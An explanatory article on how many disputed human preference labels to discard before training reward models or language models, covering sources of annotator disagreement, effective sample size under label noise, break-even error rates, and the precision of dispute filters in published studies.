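# How many disputed training labels to discard when the share of bad labels is unknown

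## What is a disputed label, and why is the share of bad ones unknown?

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. For example, a person reads two answers from a chatbot and marks one as better, and the mark becomes training data. In machine learning, this kind of recorded judgement is called a *label*, whether a person or another model supplied it. People make mistakes when they label, and they also disagree for good reasons, so any large collection contains labels that another judge would contradict. A developer can discard the contradicted labels to get cleaner data, but some of them are correct, and nobody knows in advance how many.

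### One pair, from annotator to model

Much of this data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. One pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for disagreements. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and amounts to "it depends on the person". Suppose the annotator, the person hired to label the pair, picks the shorter response.

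Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the usual next steps for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors labelled the data, ranking between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one misread prompt can spoil dozens of labels at once. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives out a score *r*. Training lowers this quantity across all the pairs:

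loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would choose the preferred response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

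With either method, the label determines which response is treated as preferred, and a wrong label swaps the two. Suppose the reward model already scores the better response 2 points higher, which corresponds to 88% confidence. A correct label then widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, while a wrong label narrows it with a weight of 0.88.

A label is *disputed* when another annotator, a reviewer doing quality control, or a checking model (a language model that the developer prompts to judge the pair) gives the opposite answer. Four annotators judged each MultiPref pair, for example, and another of them may well prefer the long necklace answer. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They left out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference,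 so a looser count would be higher.

### Where disputes come from

The simplest source of disputed labels is a slip, as when an annotator means to mark the left response but clicks the one on the right, or skims the last twenty pairs of the day. One way to look for slips is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so a clash with someone else's values can't explain the reversals. Not all of the reversals are slips, since a person can be torn between two similar answers, and with 75 comparisons the margin of error on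 the 68.0% is about ten points either way.

Labels can also be disputed because an annotator lacks expertise. A HelpSteer2 prompt asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. The answer is fluent, so an annotator who doesn't know group theory could give it a label that a mathematician would overrule. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths and coding problem. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 chatbot responses. The researchers read through cases where the workers disagreed with a model judge and tended to side with the model. They suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This finding deserves limited weight because the inspection was informal and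 the researchers had a stake in the model judge.

Two careful, competent people can disagree about a label because the instructions are ambiguous. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduces itself as a database and the other prints the command line that the real program would show, and both are fair readings. The question put to annotators can be ambiguous too. "Which response is better?" doesn't specify whether a useful but risky answer beats a safe but dull one. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they were asked separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which suggests that the lower agreement was partly the fault of the question rather than the workers.

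Annotators also disagree because their values differ. In one example, a user asks for ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government, and one response refuses while the other helps. An annotator who prizes caution and one who sees harmless fiction will label this pair in opposite ways, and neither is confused. Disagreement in which more than one label is defensible is called *label variation*. The PostgreSQL prompt is another example, and the necklace probably is too.

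Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name occurs in a document is at the objective end, where a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Identifying sexist language is at the subjective end, where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll would remove disagreement at the objective end and keep it at the subjective end, but they also point out that subjective tasks contain mistakes too. Knowing the task is therefore not enough to tell which disputed labels are mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) has a finer taxonomy that traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation within each.

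A taxonomy is hard to apply to individual cases, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, three of the researchers assigned causes to the same disputes and often disagreed, even though they had studied these disputes closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was just under 0.6 on each dataset.

### What a developer can count

A *bad* label is one that is wrong by the standard the developer intends to train towards. If the developer's house style calls for short answers, a label favouring the long necklace answer is bad, but if the developer has no view on length, neither label is bad. The standard often has gaps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, notes that comparisons between outputs lack an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs are similar.

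The *noise rate* is the share of all labels that are bad, and the *dispute rate* is the share that are disputed. Take an invented set of 1,000 labels, of which 300 are disputed:

| | Not bad | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disputed** | An expert's correct choice that a novice contradicts | A slip that a second annotator contradicts | 300 |
| **Undisputed** | An easy case that everyone gets right | An error that nobody checks, or that everyone shares | 700 |
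| **Total** | Unknown | Unknown | 1,000 |

The developer can fill in the right-hand column by comparing judgements. The four inner cells stay unknown because filling them in requires the correct answer to each pair, and a developer who had those answers would not need the labels. The same 30% dispute rate could occur with 60 bad labels among the disputed ones and 20 among the undisputed, for a noise rate of 8%, or with 180 and 120, for a noise rate of 30%. If a pair has one right answer and two annotators give it opposite labels, one label must be bad, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

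Some bad labels are never disputed, because annotators can make the same mistake. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that the crowd workers labelling for Anthropic often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The researchers had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but had not expected them to check facts in any depth. If two annotators both prefer such a response without clicking the link, they will agree on a bad label.

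The dispute rate also depends on how many annotators check each label. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, to save money, so most potential disputes went undetected. Suppose each extra annotator has a 27% chance of contradicting a given label. One extra annotator would then make 27% of the labels disputed, and three would make 61% disputed if their judgements were independent, with no change in the number of bad labels. Real disagreements cluster on the hard pairs, so the true rise would be smaller.

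### How the errors are distributed

A single noise rate is an average, so very different patterns of label errors can have the same rate. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys the patterns that researchers usually assume.

Under *random* noise, also called symmetric, every label has the same chance τ of being wrong, regardless of the example or the right answer. Under *class-dependent* noise, the chance depends on the right answer. In the survey's example, a picture of a dog is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish". For preference pairs, the classes are "A is better" and "B is better". Annotators who tend to prefer whichever response they see first would produce class-dependent noise, because they get a pair wrong more often when the second response is better.

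With *example-dependent* noise, the chance of an error depends on the example itself. It is written *p*(recorded label | right label, *x*), where *x* is the prompt and responses. For instance, a subtle flaw in a proof leads to more bad labels than a misspelt city. Preference data almost certainly has this kind of noise. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the most difficult comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, which is hard to reconcile with a single error rate. Song and colleagues note that most existing algorithms still assume noise that doesn't depend on the example's content, because example-dependent noise is complicated to model.

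Example-dependent noise can also be systematic, meaning that many annotators err in the same direction, as with the dead links. A noise rate from another dataset is not much help either, because the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%, according to the survey.

### The agreement rates that developers reported

Developers can publish how often their judges agree. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

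Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63% and 73% agreement are weaker than they sound. Kraus and Kroll advise against raw percentages for this reason. If each response wins about half the time, the corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are 0.26 and 0.46.

Newer figures look similar. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, had experts compare work from their own occupations, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The comparison with the 2022 figures is loose, because these judgements were used to evaluate models rather than train them, and if one judgement was a tie and the other a win, the pair counted as half an agreement. Still, experience and an hour's attention did not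 eliminate disagreement. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement, nearly 80% among human annotators on 300 samples and above 90% among language models doing the same task. The models' agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, since they may share the same mistakes.

These percentages measure agreement, and converting them into error rates requires further assumptions about how errors arise. Agreement can also depend heavily on procedure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with each other. They may have caught slips, settled what the instruction meant, or deferred to the most confident person.

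### Choosing where to cut

Developers still have to handle disputed labels, and they have done so in very different ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to +3, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than 2 points apart. The dataset's weighted kappa of 0.89 is very high compared with the figures above, but it was measured after the filtering, and removing disagreement raises agreement whether or not it removes errors. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements, which left 291 of 673 clear choices. It based that cut on the repeat test, in which only 29 comparisons had started out as slight preferences. Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset would work about as well as a smaller,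 more carefully checked one.

All of these are ways to rank labels by how disputed they are and discard those past a cutoff. The measure of dispute might be the share of annotators who contradict a label, the spread of their ratings or the confidence of a checking model. The cutoff sets the *discard fraction*, the share of labels that the developer removes before training. A cutoff such as "2 points apart" fixes that fraction but doesn't show how many bad labels lie on either side, so the developer has to choose it without knowing how many labels are bad.

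## What does it cost to discard too few labels or too many?

A developer who discards too few disputed labels trains on mistakes, and one who discards too many throws away correct labels along with the mistakes. For the simplest kind of error, a formula lets us compare the loss of quality with the loss of quantity by converting both to *effective sample size*, the number of perfectly labelled examples that would carry as much information as the labels the developer keeps.

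### How errors shrink a dataset

Suppose a developer wants to learn from preference pairs whether people prefer shorter answers. They do, but only slightly, so with perfect labels the shorter answer would win 52% of the time. If each label counts as +1 when it favours the shorter answer and −1 when it favours the longer one, the average is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The developer has to detect this small average despite the variation among individual labels.

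Now let label *i* have a chance *e*ᵢ of being wrong. The errors are random, independent of one another and equally likely in both directions. A wrong label turns a +1 into a −1 or the reverse, so it removes one vote from the right side and adds one to the other. The average contribution of label *i* therefore falls from 0.04 to 0.04 × (1 − 2*e*ᵢ). For *n* labels together:

lean in the total = 0.04 × Σ(1 − 2*e*ᵢ)

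typical scatter in the total ≈ √*n*

The errors barely change the scatter, since every label is still +1 or −1 and the two are still close to evenly split. How reliably the developer can detect the lean depends on the ratio of lean to scatter. Squared, this ratio is 0.04² × (Σ(1 − 2*e*ᵢ))² / *n*. For *m* perfect labels it is 0.04² × *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = (Σ(1 − 2*e*ᵢ))² / *n*

and this *m* is the effective sample size. If every label has the same error rate *e*, the formula reduces to *n*(1 − 2*e*)². A dataset with 10% of its labels wrong is then worth 64% of its nominal size, one with 25% wrong is worth 25%, and one with 40% wrong is worth only 4%. At 50% the labels are coin tosses and worth nothing.

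Equivalently, matching *m* perfect labels takes *m* / (1 − 2*e*)² noisy ones. This result goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), whose running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which reached the wrong result. If the records were perfect, a rule that misjudges a share ε of travellers would disagree with a share ε of the records, and the right rule would disagree with none. Random errors at rate *e* shrink that gap to ε(1 − 2*e*). The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, which gives the factor 1 / (1 − 2*e*)². *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (Aslam, 1995), a thesis whose part on learning was largely joint work with Scott Decatur, showed that nearly all learning algorithms in this theoretical framework have versions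 that tolerate random label errors.

The formula is still an approximation, and it works best when each pattern in the data is weak compared with the scatter, as in the 52% example. It also doesn't cover systematic errors, which can make a wrong rule fit the labels better than the right one no matter how many labels the developer collects.

### Ten thousand labels

Take an invented set of 10,000 labels, of which 3,000 are disputed. Suppose 4% of the undisputed labels are wrong. If the developer discards every disputed label, the remaining 7,000 are worth

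7,000 × (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 5,925 perfect labels.

If the developer keeps every label and 25% of the disputed ones are wrong, the sum in the formula is 7,000 × 0.92 + 3,000 × 0.50 = 7,940, and the effective sample size is 7,940² / 10,000 ≈ 6,304. Keeping the disputed labels is then better than discarding them. If 30% of them are wrong, the effective sample size falls to 5,837, and discarding them is better.

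| Share of disputed labels that are wrong | Keep all | Discard all disputed | Loss from the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,815 | 5,925 | 24% |
| 20% | 6,790 | 5,925 | 13% |
| 25% | 6,304 | 5,925 | 6% |
| 30% | 5,837 | 5,925 | 1% |
| 40% | 4,956 | 5,925 | 16% |
| 50% | 4,147 | 5,925 | 30% |

The two options do equally well at about 29%, the *break-even error rate*. Below it, the developer loses by discarding, and above it, by keeping. (Giving the disputed labels a smaller weight can beat both options.)

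The dispute rate is 30% in every row, so the developer can't use it to work out which row applies. The noise rate of the whole set would help, but the developer would need to know it precisely, because it is 10.3% when 25% of the disputed labels are wrong and 11.8% when 30% are. The choice matters less near the break-even rate, and if between 25% and 33% of the disputed labels are wrong, the worse choice loses at most about 6% of the effective sample size. The largest losses come from discarding labels that are nearly all correct and from keeping labels that are close to coin tosses.

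### What moves the break-even rate

Setting the two effective sample sizes equal gives a general expression. If a share *k* of the labels is undisputed and a share *u* of those is wrong, then

break-even error rate = ½ − ½(1 − 2*u*) × √*k* / (1 + √*k*)

With *k* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.04, the break-even rate is the 29% from the example. It depends only slightly on how noisy the undisputed labels are. It would be 27% if they were all correct and 32% if 10% of them were wrong. Noisier undisputed labels are a reason to keep more of the disputed ones, because the developer has less clean data elsewhere. The dispute rate also has little effect. With 5% of labels disputed instead of 30%, the break-even rate is 27%, and with half of them disputed it is 31%.

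If the developer can't tell which disputed labels are more likely to be wrong, discarding a random half, or any other fraction, is never the best option. When 29% of the disputed labels are wrong, discarding a random half gives an effective sample size of about 5,881, slightly less than either keeping or discarding all of them. Discarding only some of them helps only if the developer can rank them by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose 15% are wrong in the half with a single dissenter and 45% in the half that most annotators contradict, which makes 30% overall. Keeping the first half and discarding the second gives an effective sample size of 6,600, compared with 5,837 for keeping everything and 5,925 for discarding everything.

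The training budget also matters, since the calculation assumes that the developer can afford to train on every label kept. Suppose the budget covers only 7,000 labels, used once each. Seven thousand undisputed labels are worth 5,925 perfect ones, but 7,000 drawn at random from the full set are worth only about 4,413, even if just 25% of the disputed labels are wrong. The developer then loses nothing by discarding the disputed labels and should use the cleanest ones available. With a larger budget, the developer would have to train on the same 7,000 labels again. Repeating a label generally improves the model less than adding a new one, so at some point a new disputed label becomes more useful than another pass over an undisputed one. The best filter is therefore stricter for a short training run than for a long one.

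### Varying the discard fraction in practice

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, varied the discard fraction directly. They trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, the preference data Anthropic collected for Bai and colleagues' helpful and harmless assistant. In each batch, each model selected the pairs whose labels best fitted its scores, and the other model trained on that selection, leaving the worst-fitting pairs out of that step. In effect, each model was a checking model that disputed the labels of the pairs it left out.

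The researchers first flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Then they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. The figures are percentages:

| Share of each batch discarded | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| 10% | 76.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| 20% | 77.6 | 76.2 | 73.6 |
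| 30% | 75.3 | 77.2 | 74.4 |
| 40% | 76.1 | 71.5 | 69.8 |

The top row comes from a single model that saw the pairs in a similar easy-to-hard order but with no filter, so it isn't a perfect control. Still, moderate discarding improved accuracy at every noise level. But with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, discarding 40% of each batch gave lower accuracy than discarding nothing.

It is safer to read this table as showing a broad plateau between discard fractions of roughly 10% and 30% than a precise optimum. The table has no error bars, and the middle column goes from 77.1 to 76.2 to 77.2 as the discard fraction rises from 10% to 30%, so differences of a point probably mean little. The 69.8 for a 10% cut with 40% of labels flipped is also odd, since a light filter should do better than none.

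The best discard fraction was also well below the noise rate in the noisiest condition. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–30% of HH-RLHF labels were bad originally. Flipping 40% of the labels at random would bring the total to around 45%, yet discarding 30% worked best. An imperfect filter starts removing good labels long before it has removed all the bad ones.

A second experiment in the same paper tested a bigger cut on the original labels. The researchers ranked the pairs by how badly a reward model fitted them over the course of training, and trained a new reward model on only the better-fitting half. They then used this reward model to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with reference answers. The language model won 64.3% of the comparisons on harmlessness prompts, against 40.3% when the reward model had trained on all the data. On helpfulness prompts,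 it won 40.7%, against 32.0%.

This result is consistent with the formula. When half the labels are suspect, discarding them is better than keeping them if more than about 30% of them are wrong. If 20–30% of all the labels were bad and most of those were in the worse-fitting half, that half could have had an error rate of 40% or more. Some of its labels look like plain mistakes. For example, when a new cat owner asks what they need, one label ranks "What do you want to know?" above a reply that lists food, warmth and safety.

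### Where the formula is too lenient

The simulation in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) is a stricter test of the formula because it specifies every error rate. In it, 400 chatbot users each choose between two responses 50 times, which gives 20,000 labels. Each user has an attentiveness between 0 and 1. A user with attentiveness 0.6 follows the preference of a strong reward model 60% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, and so picks the wrong response 20% of the time. Attentiveness therefore equals 1 − 2*e*.

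Cai and Li's filter discards whole users rather than disputed labels. One response in each pair comes from a stronger language model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users pick the stronger model's response more often, so an algorithm can estimate each user's attentiveness from their choices. Cai and Li kept the top 80% of users by this estimate and trained a language model on their labels with DPO.

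In one simulated population, 80% of the users had attentiveness 0.98 and the rest had 0.2. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another. The formula also predicts a benefit here, since discarding all the careless users would raise the effective sample size from about 13,600 to 15,400.

In the other population, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 0.75. All 20,000 labels are worth 11,250 perfect ones, while those from the most attentive 80% of users are worth about 10,400, even if the ranking is perfect. According to the formula, then, filtering should do slight harm. But with filtering, the win rate rose from 58% to 64% on the first set of prompts and from 67% to 68% on the second.

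Cai and Li also varied the cutoff. Keeping 80% of users worked best in the population with an average attentiveness of 0.75, and a stricter cutoff worked best when the average was 0.5. The formula correctly gives a stricter cutoff for the less attentive population, but it is far too lenient. Even if each user's attentiveness were known exactly, it would discard only about 1% of users in the first population and 8% in the second.

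Another of their results suggests why. When both responses came from the same language model, the users' choices gave no clue to who was careful, so the filter in effect discarded a random fifth of the data. This had no visible effect on the win rate, which was 59% with or without the filter. Filtering on the users' true attentiveness, which a real developer wouldn't know, removed the careless users and raised the win rate to 67%.

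Wrong labels seem to do more harm in DPO than just diluting the information in the correct ones. This may be because the DPO loss has the same shape as the reward model's, so once the model is confident, a wrong label can change it more than a correct one. That explanation is a guess, and the win rates have no margins of error. If the pattern holds with real annotators, the true break-even rate for DPO is lower than 29%, and a developer close to break-even should lean towards discarding.

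### Why reports of the damage differ

In some experiments, label noise hardly matters. According to the formula, flipping 40% of the labels destroys 96% of the information, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored 66.5% on RewardBench with the original labels and 64.4% with 40% of them flipped.

Flipping labels can cut a dataset's effective sample size to 4% without lowering a reward model's accuracy much, if the dataset is large enough. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training labels, and 4% of that is still equivalent to some 6,400 clean ones. If a reward model learns most of what it can from the first few thousand labels, losing the rest has little effect on accuracy. On Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated set of 80,000 pairs, the same amount of flipping cut accuracy from 83.9% to 60.6%, because that reward model had learned more from its labels.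 Effective sample size measures information, and the same loss of information can lower accuracy by different amounts on different datasets.

Results also depend on what the researchers measure. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on clean labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped, then used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. A separate reward model stood in for a human judge. The language model trained with the clean reward model won 74.3% of its comparisons, compared with 48.7% for the one trained with the noisy reward model. The judge's scores for the second language model fell late in training.

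The two tests probably measure different things, because a two-point drop in accuracy would otherwise be hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 25 points. RewardBench checks a reward model on existing responses. Reinforcement learning generates new responses and reinforces the ones that score highest, including any that the reward model overrates. Those overrated responses matter more the longer training continues, so a reward model that overrates a few more kinds of response can do nearly as well on a fixed test but produce much worse results when used for training.

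DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and label noise hurt it less in the same paper. With 20% of the labels flipped, its win rate (counting a tie as half a win) fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. Two researchers can therefore both be right when one reports reward-model accuracy and finds label noise nearly harmless, while the other reports win rates after reinforcement learning and finds it severe. The developer cares about the final model, so the damage is best measured there.

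The noise level in these experiments is realistic if the estimates by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), which Zhang and colleagues reprint, are right. They put the noise rate at 21–27% in TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons, and at 36–42% in SHP, another open dataset. If the errors are random, the effective sample size would be 21–34% of the nominal size in TL;DR and only 3–8% in SHP.

### Some models lose more than others

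The harm from a bad label also depends on the model that learns from it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with definite answers. The labels are reference answers, and the model earns a reward when its answer matches one. For a share of the 2,048 problems, the researchers replaced the reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer.

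With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Alibaba's Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Meta's Llama models got worse on those subjects once half were wrong. Qwen models also got worse at that point on graph problems, which are rare in the text models first learn from. The effective-sample-size formula does not apply here because it assumes two possible labels and random errors. These problems have many possible wrong answers, and the researchers chose the ones each model was already prone to give.

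Rahman and colleagues also tested the effect of having less data. A small Qwen model specialised in maths gained almost 30 points on a standard maths test by training on eight problems, before its training reward levelled off. Training on 2,048 problems gave it little or no advantage at that stage. The Llama models needed at least 512 problems to make meaningful progress.

For Qwen on maths, then, a developer could discard most of the disputed labels or none of them without much effect. For Llama, discarding too many or too few does a lot of harm. The researchers didn't discard any labels, so they measured the harm from each mistake separately and not the trade-off between them. Qwen's tolerance may also be less impressive than it looks. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, which would make sense if the training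 mainly brings out abilities that a model already has.

The researchers attribute the difference between the two model families to what the models learned before reinforcement learning, not to anything fixed about either family. To test this, they trained a Llama model further on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text and then on worked examples of reasoning. It could then improve even with 70% of the labels wrong, whereas the standard Llama model had made no progress at that level. A discard fraction that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even if the labels haven't changed.

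## How well does disagreement pick out wrong labels?

A *dispute filter*, which discards the labels that other judges contradict most strongly, is useful only if those labels are more likely to be wrong. In studies that tested this, contradicted labels were wrong far more often than average, but many were correct.

### Building the filter

Measuring disagreement requires more than one judgement on each pair. To build a test for reward models, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had three doctoral students label every item and discarded 15% of the items because the preferences conflicted. But *Whose Gold?* (2026) found few preference datasets that keep each annotator's labels. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, only one person rated each conversation, and the original release of HelpSteer2 contained only aggregated scores. A developer with data like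 this has to pay for more judgements or get them from models.

The simplest way to turn the judgements into a score is to take the *minority share*, the fraction of judges who did not choose the most popular option. If three of four judges prefer response A, the minority share is 25%. Another score is *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the share of judges who chose an option. With only two options, entropy ranks pairs in the same order as the minority share. The rankings can differ when judges may also call a tie. With five judges, a 3–2 split between A and B and a 3–1–1 split between A, B and a tie both have a minority share of 40%, but the first has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the second 1.37.

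A developer can also look for wrong labels using *strength of preference*, the gap between an annotator's ratings of the two responses or between a reward model's scores for them. This assumes that labels are least reliable when the two responses are close in quality. Or the developer can have a committee of reward models judge each pair and count how many contradict the label.

The last steps are to rank the labels and choose a cutoff, but having few judges makes the ranking coarse. Two or three judges choosing between two responses can only agree or split, so the minority share has only two possible values. If 3,000 of 10,000 pairs are split, a developer who wants to discard 1,000 has to pick them at random from the 3,000, and a random cut within a group is never the best option. Four judges give three values (0%, 25% and 50%), and nine give five. With three judges, the developer can discard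 only the outvoted label. When two judges split, there is no majority, so the developer has to discard both labels or neither.

### Precision and recall

A filter's *precision* is the share of discarded labels that were bad, and its *recall* is the share of bad labels that it discarded.

In the invented set of 10,000 labels used earlier, 30% of the 3,000 disputed labels and 4% of the other 7,000 are wrong, which makes 900 + 280 = 1,180 bad labels. Among the disputed labels, 15% of the 1,500 that only one judge contradicts are wrong, and so are 45% of the 1,500 that most judges contradict.

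| Labels discarded | Number | Bad ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that most judges contradict | 1,500 | 675 | 45% | 57% |
| All disputed labels | 3,000 | 900 | 30% | 76% |
| A random selection | 3,000 | 354 | 12% | 30% |

Lowering the cutoff raises recall and reduces precision. Recall can't go above 76% unless the developer also discards undisputed labels, because 280 of the bad labels are undisputed.

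A filter is useful if its precision exceeds the break-even error rate, which is about 29% here, so precision doesn't have to reach 50%. But the developer should check the precision of the last batch of labels discarded, not just the average. Discarding all the disputed labels gives an average precision of 30%, just above break-even, but only 15% of the 1,500 labels with a single dissenter are wrong, so the developer does better to keep those.

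To calculate precision or recall, a developer has to know which labels are bad. A few research teams have tried to find out by having people examine disputed labels closely.

### Annotators who check their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to reconsider their own labels. Four annotators labelled 500 items, deciding whether a statement was true, false or undetermined given a short premise, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it endorsed their own explanation in this second round.

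In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to be judged is that they can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators marked the statement as true, but everyone later rejected the explanation for that label, including the annotator who wrote it. Two marked the statement as undetermined because the premise gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted this explanation. The fourth marked it as false and later took that back, although two colleagues found the explanation sensible.

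Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (14.7%) were errors by this definition. The items still had 1.5 valid labels each on average, so the annotators stood by much of their disagreement. The items came from a pool known to be contentious, so these rates don't apply to ordinary data.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the labels by suspicion in several ways and checked the 100 most suspicious:

| Ranking | Precision | Recall |
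|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| How poorly a small model learned the label | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| How few of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 35.0% | 27.3% |
| How few of the four annotators chose the label | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 46.0% | 35.9% |
| The other annotators' ratings of the explanations | 47.0% | 36.7% |

Labels flagged by counting how many annotators chose them were wrong almost three times as often as labels picked at random. Still, more than half of the flagged labels were valid, and nearly all of these reflected label variation, where an item has more than one valid answer. In the human and GPT-4 rankings, at most 11 of the top 100 labels were valid labels for items with only one valid answer.

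The 42% also overstates how well the filter works. A label counts as an error only if everyone who chose it changes their mind, which is more likely when one person chose it than when four did. Rare labels would therefore be counted as errors more often even if they were no less accurate.

The annotator count takes only four values, so it leaves many ties. Breaking the ties with the small model's training record raised average precision, which summarises precision across all cutoffs, from 40.8% to 50.4%. No single ranking did as well. The small model's ranking correlated only weakly with the human ones, which is probably why it helped.

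These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current checking model may do better. Even with a newer model, the results would depend on who decides what counts as an error. If a label needed the approval of the other annotators instead of its author, 236 of the 878 labels would be errors, not 129, and every precision figure would change. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), even the medical experts and fact checkers who adjudicated errors in medical text often disagreed with one another. The researchers suggest treating their verdicts as one more view of the data rather than the truth.

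### Votes from a committee of reward models

Reward models can supply extra judgements when hiring more annotators is too expensive. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight of the highest-scoring reward models of the time to check the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. All eight models disagreed with the label in 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed in another 18.7%. In one pair where all eight disagreed, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The reply labelled as better suggests asking the dog, while the other suggests a bed and toys.

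To find out why labels were disputed, the researchers had three new judges reassess 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement. The judges could also call both responses good or both bad. When all eight models and most of the new judges opposed the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabelling. Where the new judges disagreed with each other, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases, while differences in taste, criteria or strictness explained 94%.

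The filter's precision is lower than 64%, because that figure leaves out the pairs where the new judges didn't oppose the label. The published percentages fit 21 mislabelled pairs out of 33, which would be about half of the 40 sampled, give or take 15 points. That is good precision, but the recall would be poor. A unanimous committee flags 7.1% of the dataset, and half of that is less than 4%. One estimate is that 20–30% of HH-RLHF labels are bad, and if so, the committee finds fewer than one in five of them.

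The eight reward models are also not fully independent of one another. Seven were built on Meta's Llama or Mistral's models, and at least four were trained on HH-RLHF itself and may have learned some of its mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues then trained language models with DPO on filtered data, and another reward model scored their answers. The average score was 5.30 with the original labels. It was 5.49 after discarding the 7% of labels that all eight models contradicted, and 7.14 after discarding the 26% that most of the models contradicted. Flipping some labels and discarding others gave a score of 7.32.

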